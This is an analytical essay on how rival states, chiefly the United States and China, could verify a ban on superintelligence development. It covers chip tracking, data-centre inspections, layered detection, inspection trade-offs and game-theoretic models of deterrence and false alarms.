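The political scientist Andrew Kydd explained why the size of a gesture matters in his work on reassurance, including *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A gesture builds trust only if a state that planned to exploit its rival would be unwilling to make it. An aggressive state must therefore stand to lose more by making the gesture than it could gain by being trusted, but the loss must be small enough for a state that really wants to cooperate to accept. Kydd used this to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev convinced the West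 that Soviet aims had changed. In 1988 Gorbachev promised to cut half a million troops, which a leader planning to invade Western Europe would have been unlikely to do.

Superintelligence makes it harder for a cautious government to find a gesture that an aggressive one wouldn't copy. If tricking a rival into stopping could bring world domination, an aggressive government would make very large sacrifices to be trusted, perhaps larger than a cautious government could bear. An open pause is also weak evidence that a government has no secret program, because a government with a covert project would be happy to pause its public one if that made its rival relax.

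A pause by the leader is still better evidence than a promise, because the leader gives up something it visibly values. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state that believably fears a race can help prevent one, and stopping while ahead is one way to make that fear believable. A follower's pause is less convincing, since the leader may think the follower had little chance of winning anyway.

The rival may take restraint for weakness. It might conclude that public pressure or technical trouble forced the leading state to stop, and that pushing harder will win further concessions. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States has a large lead, which suggests that giving up some of that lead would weaken the American position. Rivals also do not always return restraint. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after the United States renounced its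 own.

The rival may instead keep its gain and continue developing. How much the pausing state loses then depends on where the rival's progress comes from. In the simple version of Gan's model, with the 12-month catch-up time, a three-month pause shrinks the gap by about 40%. If the leader then returns to its old speed, the follower has less to absorb from it and falls behind again, and the leader recovers half of the remaining lost ground about every five months. But a follower that relies entirely on its own research keeps everything it gained.

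A leader can test a rival that depends on it by pausing briefly, without losing much, provided the leader can tell whether the rival has responded. Letting inspectors into data centres would be more informative than a pause, because an honest government would lose some secrecy but a cheat could lose its whole project.

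## How rival states could check each other

To verify that a rival was obeying a ban on superintelligence, inspectors would have to count existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, look for undeclared data centres, check what the declared ones are doing, and monitor research. Some of this work could start now, but nobody yet knows how to do all of it.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a new international body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections. The United States and China would also use their intelligence agencies to run their own checks, and the international body would have to share everything it learned with both countries. Scher and colleagues believe that neither country would be satisfied with anyone else's analysis.

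### Counting existing chips

The draft requires states to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Each state would submit a register of chip locations, types, quantities and serial numbers within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stayed in place. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, physical counts could begin immediately. Some visits would be unnecessary if chips reported their own location, but those chips would need better protection against tampering than current ones have.

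To find undeclared chips, inspectors would compare the registers of declared chips with the sales records of chipmakers, server companies and distributors, and look for chips that were sold but never declared. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified government program got its chips through channels that left a record, but records are least useful for finding smuggled chips.

The limit is 16 H100s because a group that small would need about two years to exceed the draft's training limit. Finding every larger group would be slow. The draft's text gives states 120 days, but under its search timetable they would still be looking for groups of 16 to 100 two years later, which seems more realistic. Inspectors would be monitoring groups of more than 10,000 on the first day under the same timetable, and those above 1,000 by the tenth. Most AI chips are in a small number of large facilities,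 so inspectors could account for the majority early on.

### Watching new production

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The chokepoints include TSMC, ASML and the two or three companies that dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. A member of MIRI's team suggests that inspectors could put cameras in the factories and count components at several stages of production, to check that the totals match and that workers dispose of defective parts properly. Inspectors would then track the finished chips to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

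Monitoring chip production requires access more than new technology, and such access has a precedent. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving them. Monitoring would miss chips made before it began, and it would have to cover China's growing chip industry as well as Taiwan's. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for chips.

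### Finding undeclared data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat. Inspectors could then visit places with unusually high power use to check what they are used for.

Smaller sites are harder to find. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements of how hard clusters of each size are to find with their estimates of how quickly those clusters would exceed the training limit.

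| H100-equivalents | Time to exceed the training limit | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Difficult below about this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

These times assume lower-precision arithmetic than the earlier three-day estimate for 10,000 chips, so they are shorter. A cluster of 1,000 chips is a particular problem because it could break the limit in under two weeks and inspectors might never find it. But building superintelligence would take much more than breaking the limit. The covert project in the Plan A scenario has 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would be very conspicuous in one place.

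They might not all be in one place, however. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given number of chips can do.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
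- Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

If a secret program can be spread across separate sites, inspectors have to check small data centres as well as large ones. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding hidden buildings. Scher and colleagues think satellites and power data would do little to reveal small clusters, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, black-market monitoring, and whistleblowers.

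A state that suspects a particular site could request a challenge inspection. Under the draft, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But every member of the Executive Council must consent to an inspection, and the council at first consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. MIRI modelled this part of the draft on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A government that feared a secret program would probably insist on a rule closer to the Convention's.

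A veto would at least attract suspicion. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if a rival refuses to cooperate, an inspecting state could presume cheating, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing AI systems, so inspectors would have to distinguish running an old model from training a new one. The simplest way to rule out training is to switch the chips off and check that they stay off. This works today, but the chips can't be used for anything while they are off. The draft would require it wherever inspectors could not verify how a state was using its chips.

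A less costly method is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, because chips have to exchange much more data to train a model than to run a finished one. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips, but make the links between groups too slow for a large training run. The chips could still run finished models to answer users' questions. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The limit would become less reliable if new training methods needed less data exchange.

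To check how a rival uses its chips, inspectors need a record of what the chips did. Baker and colleagues describe three sources for this record: security features inside the chips, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The chips' owner would declare each computing job, and inspectors would rerun random parts of the declared jobs on secure computers to see whether the results matched. They would also check that the declared jobs accounted for nearly all of the chips' work.

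Baker and colleagues believe states could probably get around the chips' built-in security, the network devices and the sensors until all three have been substantially researched and tested. Owners might have to replace chips whose security is too weak. The best network devices would require changes to proprietary hardware, and a small violation could go unnoticed within the sensors' margin of error. Precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of sensors or network devices, one for every chip.

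Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about timing. They conclude that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and deploy monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months, whereas new features inside chips would take several years. They also say the cost and difficulty of installing network devices at scale are still unknown, so several months looks like a best case.

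A harder problem is that someone could use an existing AI system to do research toward superintelligence without training anything new. Given METR's finding about AI research at Anthropic, inspectors would probably have to know what people were using the permitted systems for. Scher and colleagues warn that such monitoring gets harder the longer AI advances before a ban, and might become impossible.

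In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya treats the secret use of approved models for forbidden purposes as the hardest violation to catch. The proposed system would record evidence of everything the chips compute and then audit random samples. Cankaya aims for a system that fits existing hardware, takes weeks or months to install, and costs less than 10% of what the chips cost, and invites experts to find faults in the design.

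### Watching research and researchers

Verification is weakest for research. MIRI's draft restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training outside monitored facilities, and on making or designing better AI chips. But a member of MIRI's team admits that the organisation doesn't yet have a good working definition of restricted research, or a settled approach to checking for it. Inspectors would need such a definition to report violations reliably.

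Chip controls help less here than one might expect. Research found that about two thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s, and the draft leaves groups of that size unmonitored. About two thirds also used less than 10^22 FLOP in their experiments, too little to require permission. The team member concludes that chip controls alone would prevent only about a third of algorithmic innovation, though the research is early and has many caveats.

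MIRI has a plan for catching new methods when someone tries to use them at scale. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips would be allowed to use only techniques from an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. The plan does not cover a project with its own hidden chips.

The other approach is to watch people. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside companies that used to develop AI. Each US nuclear power plant already has two resident government inspectors. Tracking a few hundred leading researchers seems feasible, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people exploring an unusual approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice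 than a large project. Some of these methods need no new technology, but nobody has shown that they would work for AI research.

Watching people will also reveal less as AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues expect some humans to stay involved, as managers or to build and maintain data centres, but fewer people may understand what a project is for.

If states failed to control research, the search for data centres would eventually become less effective too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI system to a given level has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued in secret, a job that took 10,000 chips at the start of a ban would take about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four. Inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they could easily miss one with 120. Secret research would presumably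 be slower than the work of a whole industry, so the decline would probably take longer.

### Combining several checks

Since every method misses something, Baker and colleagues propose using six layers together. They add whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence to the three technical sources of evidence. Suppose that three layers each have a 40% chance of catching a covert project (an illustrative figure, since nobody has measured it). If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is

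0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

So together they catch it about 78% of the time. Six such layers would catch it 95% of the time.

The sum fails if the layers share a weakness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some common flaw disables all three, and that otherwise each has an 80% chance of success. Each layer still catches 40% of projects on average. But together they now catch only

0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.496

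That is about 50%, instead of 78%.

Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but this describes some layers less convincingly than others. Whistleblower programs, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on someone inside the project revealing it, deliberately or by accident, so a small and loyal staff would weaken all three. These are also the layers that states could set up soonest, so an agreement signed in the near future would depend most on the checks most likely to fail together.

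The layers sometimes strengthen one another. For example, a state would need engineers to help it defeat the technical checks, and any of them could reveal the cheating.

Extra layers help only if they cover the route a cheat would take. Three layers might give a 78% chance of catching misuse of a declared data centre. But if only one layer covers undeclared data centres, and it has a 40% chance of detecting one, a state that knows this will use an undeclared data centre and face only that 40% chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a whole system by its weakest part.

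More checks also mean more false alarms. If each layer wrongly reports a violation in 5% of years, three independent layers will produce at least one false alarm in about 14% of years, and six in about 26%. Cankaya notes that a mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a software error, or a cosmic ray that flips one bit in a chip. The agreement will soon collapse if the inspecting state treats every fault as cheating, but accepting every excuse makes cheating safer. Cankaya suggests testing the equipment beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on steps for further disclosure when something looks wrong, though the details are still undecided.

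### What inspections give away

States often refuse inspections, even though inspections could reassure both sides. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same access may show a rival how to attack it.

In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. A deal without inspectors is possible only if

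δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that intelligence detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates for the two states together. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapon than after being caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the weight states give to the next period. The left side is the most a cheat could expect to lose if the other state rewarded it as generously as possible for complying, and the right side is what it could expect to gain.

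If the condition fails, letting inspectors in can help by raising τ. But inspectors may also learn where a state's forces are weak, which would improve the inspecting state's chances in a war. If they learn enough, the inspecting state may gain more by breaking the deal and using what it learned. Sometimes no level of access gives one side enough information while keeping the other safe, so no deal is possible.

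A decisive strategic advantage would make G enormous, so a ban on superintelligence would probably need much more openness than an ordinary arms treaty. The model may even understate how much, because it assumes that everyone learns when an attempt succeeds and that the other state can then withdraw the benefits of the deal. A state that had just built a superintelligence it could control might not care about losing those benefits.

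Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War although it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. So a state that refuses inspectors may not be cheating.

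In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies and found that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. States have reached almost no agreements on such technologies, which include drones and cyber weapons. The military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but it has a narrower range of uses, so states could allow intrusive inspections without exposing much else.

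A ban on superintelligence would apply to civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell which kind they are inspecting. But they would still have to distinguish forbidden from permitted computing, and the data centres they inspect may hold company secrets, personal data and military plans.

### Military and intelligence sites

A rival's secret project would probably be at a military or intelligence site, where foreign inspectors are least welcome. MIRI's draft does not exempt these sites, but it allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners there. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that many of their data centres have nothing to do with AI. They leave the details to negotiation, and worry that different rules for different sites could seem unfair. Unless the automated checks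 are very good, verification would be weakest at the sites a rival suspects most.

Several proposals try to limit what inspectors learn. In Cankaya's design, the inspected state keeps its records and gives the other side only a digital fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the record, but it would no longer match if someone changed the record. The inspecting state later picks some records at random. The inspected state enters them into a sealed computer on its own site, which outputs only an answer in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether a job broke the rules.

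Harack and colleagues propose that rivals check each other in a neutral data centre that they build and guard together. They also suggest research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor but which a military could move to secret locations. These ideas need more development. A simpler one, which governments could start on now, is to stop putting AI hardware next to other secret equipment, so that inspectors who later visit the hardware see less of that equipment.

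The fingerprints and the neutral data centre can be used to check only the chips a state has declared, and a covert project would use undeclared ones. To establish that a closed building contains no AI chips, somebody has to look inside or infer it from other evidence. A brief visit might be enough, because anyone who walked in would notice the server racks and cooling equipment of a large data centre. An inspector would not need to read a document or touch a computer. Checking electricity records would reveal even less of what the state wants to keep secret.

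Some agencies would refuse even that. Their rivals would then have to depend on their own spies and on chip counts. If inspectors could trace nearly all of the world's AI chips to declared sites, it would matter much less what was inside the buildings they couldn't enter, so thorough chip records may be the best substitute for access.

### Whether the two sides could agree

Even if all these checks worked, the two governments would still have to want the agreement. Friedman makes this criticism of Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but it can't make the rule acceptable to a state that thinks it gets too little in return. A deal that gives China access to American research and time to catch up may be unacceptable to Washington, while one that preserves a decisive American lead would look like containment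 to Beijing. Friedman adds that two governments may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should have the most power afterwards.

Friedman also doubts that verification would ever remove the need for trust, because states would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. The timetable is also a problem. Plan A would cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, but its own assessment is that core verification work has not started or is not on track. It puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%.

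The objection about sharing research applies less to MIRI's draft, which would ban the most important research instead of sharing it. But the draft would require the United States to give up its lead, which Washington may find as hard to accept as sharing research. MIRI's team member thinks that leaders who understood the danger would agree even to fairly invasive inspections, and that a lack of political will is currently a bigger obstacle than any physical constraint. Harack and colleagues also say that their optimistic conclusions depend on political will.

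In response to this sort of argument, Friedman says that Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer less capable AI that they control to an agreement that exposes their research and weakens the Party. That seems plausible, and it could also be true of an American administration. A government that fears extinction has a strong reason to accept inspectors, but it might fear whoever sends them just as much.

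Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged approach, in which the two countries voluntarily disclose some information and test their verification methods before the full agreement takes effect. Building up slowly would let each side find out what inspections reveal before it has to depend on them. But it would also give companies more time to make chips that inspectors would later have to find, and researchers more time to reduce the number of chips a covert project needs.

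## How likely and how early detection must be

No inspection system would catch every breach of a ban, so governments have to decide how likely detection must be. They could aim for deterrence, which requires detection to be likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, or for reassurance, which requires it to be likely enough that a state can keep complying even while it suspects its rival. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) aims for deterrence. Since perfect verification is impossible, she wants cheating to be detectable and to carry serious enough consequences that complying becomes the rational choice. But a government that fears a secret program wants reassurance, which often requires a higher chance of detection.

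### What detection changes

Let D be the chance that a state catches a cheating rival in time to respond, and suppose that a cheat caught in time gets only a race, worth P. A state that fully trusts its rival should then comply if

D > (T − R) / (T − P)

This is the deterrence standard. If R is already greater than T, the state doesn't need to be deterred, and its only reason to cheat is fear. Detection reduces that fear by making a rival's secret project less likely to succeed. It also makes the state's own cheating less likely to benefit it.

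The effect is large even with the extreme-stakes payoffs (R = 10, T = 9.9, S = −100, P = 1), which made a one-in-a-thousand suspicion enough to justify cheating.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Critical confidence level |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 99% | 10% |

If each side has a 50% chance of catching the other in time, a state should keep complying until it thinks there is more than an 8% chance that its rival is cheating. If the chance of catching the other in time is 90%, it should comply even if it thinks cheating is almost as likely as not. These figures assume that a state that catches its rival in time can always get back to an even race.

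### The Cold War test

American officials used a similar idea to judge nuclear treaties. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes arms negotiator Paul Nitze's definition of "effective verification" from hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and deny the other side the benefit.

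This test excludes small breaches by design. The CIA's *SALT II*, an earlier paper on a treaty limiting long-range missiles, explains that verification was meant to secure the treaty's benefits, not to win technical points. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker made the test a little stricter, adding that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

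Nitze's test is mainly about protecting the state that complies, but a verification system that passes it also deters violations, because a rival gains nothing from cheating if the other side can always cancel the benefit. CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* made this point about the INF Treaty, and Carnegie Endowment (2020) made it about New START, arguing that verification must not tempt either side to try a breakout.

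The INF Treaty also showed that a treaty can survive the discovery of undeclared missiles. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The United States had not known that East Germany had any. The Soviet Union had failed to declare 72 of these missiles, which it said it had transferred to three allies before the treaty took effect. American officials concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. But it had also destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the US government still judged in 1993 that the treaty had strengthened Western security.

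Nitze's test is much harder to pass when cheating could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage. Seventy-two extra missiles could not disarm the United States, but one hidden superintelligence project might. A state that discovers extra missiles late can still build more of its own while its existing weapons protect it, but a response might achieve nothing once a rival has built a superintelligence it controls. The complying state therefore has to find the project early enough to finish responding before then. It does not know exactly when that deadline is, because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would take.

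### A 32% chance can be enough to deter

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how much monitoring a pause between a leading country and a follower would need. The game goes as follows:

1. The leader proposes a monitoring intensity, m, which is the average number of findings per month that a secret program would produce. If the follower refuses, both countries race.
2. If it accepts, each country pays 27m for the monitoring, in the same units as the payoffs.
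3. Each country then either pauses or secretly carries on.
4. If only one carries on, the other has a response window of w months in which a finding would still be useful. If a finding comes in time, the other country restarts and they race. If none comes, the breakout succeeds.

Findings arrive at random, so the chance of catching a breakout in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

Gan's payoffs, as before, are R = 2.5, T = 3.2, S = 0.6 and P = 1.0. T is above R, so these countries do need deterring. A country that cheats on a complying rival gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the rival catches it, so a 32% chance of being caught (0.7/2.2) is enough to make cheating unattractive.

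With a response window of 12 months, a 32% chance of detection requires an m of only about 0.032. At that rate, detection takes about 31 months on average. Monitoring this weak deters a rational cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

If the chance of detection is exactly 32%, cheating is worth the same as complying when the rival complies, and more than complying when the rival cheats. Any doubt about the rival therefore makes cheating the better choice. If the chance of detection rises to 40%, the same payoffs imply that a country should comply when it is at least 57% confident that its rival will too.

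Better monitoring costs more, and each country will pay at most 1.5 for it, because that is how much more the country gains from a pause than from a race. At Gan's price, that maximum buys a 49% chance of catching a breakout, and the critical confidence level is then 36%. Cutting a cheat's chance of success to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and the countries would agree to pay for it only if the price fell by more than three quarters.

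### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that breaks out later in the pause has more of it and catches up sooner. Monitoring therefore has to produce findings faster as the pause goes on, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up (months) | Longest average wait for a finding that still deters (months) | Value of complying, after paying for monitoring |
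|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 neither is willing to pay for enough monitoring. Their willingness ends at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. A treaty that required inspectors to detect any breakout within a year would become inadequate even earlier. If the follower broke out at month 12 and inspectors detected it ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

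Halving the price of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. A breakout begun after that could not succeed before the pause ends. Doubling the price rules out an agreement from the start. Cooperation is also shorter if the leader is slow to restart after a finding. It lasts only to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two.

The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. That makes complying worth more, so both countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. If the price of monitoring stays the same, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. If verifying the safety research raises that price, the gain is smaller, and it disappears once the price has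 risen by about 27%.

### When the model applies

The shrinking window is mainly a problem for agreements that let computing power keep growing. Gan's follower breaks out by restarting its whole national program, with all the chips it has acquired during the pause. A covert project limited to chips hidden before a ban would not gain computing power this way, and its chips would gradually wear out. Better algorithms could still shorten the time it needs. If they improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the effect would be nearly the same as that of Gan's fourfold annual growth in computing power, though a ban on research would presumably slow the improvement.

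A covert project with few chips would also take longer, giving inspectors more time to find it. If a monitoring system had a 32% chance of finding a secret program within 12 months, and that rate held, it would have a 95% chance of finding one that took eight years, the rough estimate for the median covert project under Plan A. But a few hidden chips are harder to notice than a restarted national program. If the detection rate were a tenth as high, the chance over eight years would be only 26%.

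Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time to detect cheating. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that at Gan's price, but at half the price an agreement could at least begin. If the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, as Parrack estimates, Gan's variations imply that cooperation would end between month 2.5 and month 8.

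The threat to restart must also be believable. In the game, a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, but in the scenario Gan simulates, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance. A leader that discovered a breakout that early would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower can predict this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, however, the countries gain so little from pausing that they almost immediately stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring.

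All of these dates depend on payoffs and a price that Gan chose for illustration. Some of the other assumptions make an agreement look easier than it would be. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that monitoring uses resources but reveals no secrets. Gan also keeps the leader's own response window, which matters if the leader cheats, at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, cooperation could end at month 12.4. Even when an agreement is possible, both countries racing is still an equilibrium.

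Gan makes one assumption that works in the other direction, counting the follower's breakout as a success once the follower overtakes the paused leader. If only finishing first is decisive, the breakout would fail, because the leader can still restart on schedule and win.

### A defector's chance of winning

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simpler model. They propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used and could also block forbidden uses. To see whether an agreement based on such devices would last, they give mutual compliance a value of 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe a value of 0. Neither side gains by defecting first if

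V × (1 − d) × q < 1

V is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first side to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. If V is 1.5 and d is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as q is below 0.74.

Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 for V as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put V between 2 and 10, while a state content with what it had would put it near 1. They loosely based the 10% on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race.

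Detection lowers q, the defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If the other side notices at once, the race is roughly even and q is close to 0.5. Suppose a defector caught in time has an even chance of winning, and one that escapes detection is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe. Then the chance of catching it must be above 52% for q to be below 0.74. That is higher than Gan's 32%, but in both models detection can deter defection without being close to certain.

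The result is very sensitive to ambition. If V is 2, q has to be below 0.56, which requires an 89% chance of catching a defector. If V is above about 2.2, even instant detection is not enough, because an even chance of winning is already worth more than the agreement. A higher risk of catastrophe has the opposite effect. With V at 1.5, a risk above one third makes the agreement stable however slow detection is. (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/V, but it follows from their condition that it should be 1 − 1/V.)

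Here too, an agreement can deter states from defecting without reassuring them about their rivals. With q at 0.74, a state whose rival defects first has an expected value of about 0.35, roughly a third of what the agreement was worth to it. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. Allowing for that would make defecting somewhat more tempting, because losing the race would be less bad than a catastrophe.

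### Why inspectors should commit in advance

Game theorists have studied how inspectors should act when the other side is trying to outwit them. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty's *Compliance Quantified* (1996) is a book on the subject, and Gan cites it for its work on deterrence and the timing of inspections.

Suppose that an inspection always finds a breach, and that a state gains 0.7 if it cheats undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, as in Gan's example. Inspecting at random 32% of the time is then enough to deter cheating. But inspections cost money, so if the inspecting state is sure that its rival has been deterred, it will want to stop, and then the rival will want to cheat.

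With no commitment, the only equilibrium is for both states to act unpredictably. Say an inspection costs the inspecting state 1 and catching a breach is worth 20. The rival then cheats one time in twenty, which is just often enough to make inspections worthwhile. Harsher punishment lets the inspecting state inspect less often but doesn't change how often the rival cheats.

The inspecting state can do better by binding itself in advance to inspect slightly more than 32% of the time, whatever it believes about its rival. The rival's best choice is then never to cheat. This is a good reason to write a minimum number of inspections into a ban, so that governments don't let them lapse after a few quiet years.

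Random checks work best against large breaches. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in a thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. But they note that a cheat might need only one compromised device to smuggle a powerful AI model out of the monitored system, and the sample would almost certainly not include that device.

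### Most alarms may be false

When cheating is rare, most alarms from even a fairly good detection system will be false. The three independent layers of checks in the earlier example together catch 78% of covert projects and raise a false alarm in 14% of years. If there is a 2% chance that the rival is cheating, then in 1,000 such cases, 20 states would be cheating and 980 would be honest. The checks would catch about 16 of the cheats but would also raise an alarm about 140 of the honest states, so only about one alarm in ten would be real.

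Governments could wait until at least two of the three layers raise an alarm. Half of these alarms would be real, but the system would catch only 35% of cheats. That rate is still just enough to deter the countries in Gan's example, but would do little to calm a government that was already afraid.

False alarms also weaken deterrence if states treat them as proof of cheating. If every alarm in Gan's example led to a race, a country that complied would still have a 14% chance each year of ending up in one, so complying would be worth less. The chance of catching a cheat would have to rise from 32% to 42% to compensate. Even if nobody cheated, the agreement would have a better than even chance of collapsing within five years. Investigating each alarm avoids this but leaves less time to respond.

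Nuclear test monitoring had this problem from the beginning. In 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to check a ban on nuclear tests. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be impossible to tell apart from underground explosions of about five kilotons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* If a country carried out one secret test a year, at least 95% of the suspicious signals would be earthquakes.

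A false accusation can last for years. In 1987 the United States said the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The evidence was seismic, and analysts hadn't properly allowed for the geological differences between the Soviet test site and the American one in Nevada. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing that year, recalls that the agencies involved split three to three and President Reagan broke the tie. The United States withdrew the charge in 1990, after scientists took measurements at the Soviet site. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the accusation, because it eased pressure on the United States to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

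### What quiet years show

Years without a finding should make a government less suspicious if inspectors had a real chance of finding something. Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a covert project, and that inspectors would have a 20% chance of finding one each year. The chance that the project exists falls to 8.2% after one year with no finding, 5.4% after three, and 3.5% after five.

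If inspectors had only a 5% chance each year of finding a secret project, five years without a finding would lower the government's suspicion only to 7.9%. If half of the projects the government worries about are of a kind that inspectors can't find, its suspicion will never fall much below 5%. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how good the inspections are.

A rival may be hiding a secret project very well, but a nervous government can't infer this from inspectors finding nothing, because they would also find nothing if the rival were complying. Finding nothing is evidence of cheating only if that result is more likely when a rival cheats than when it complies, and inspections would not normally work that way.

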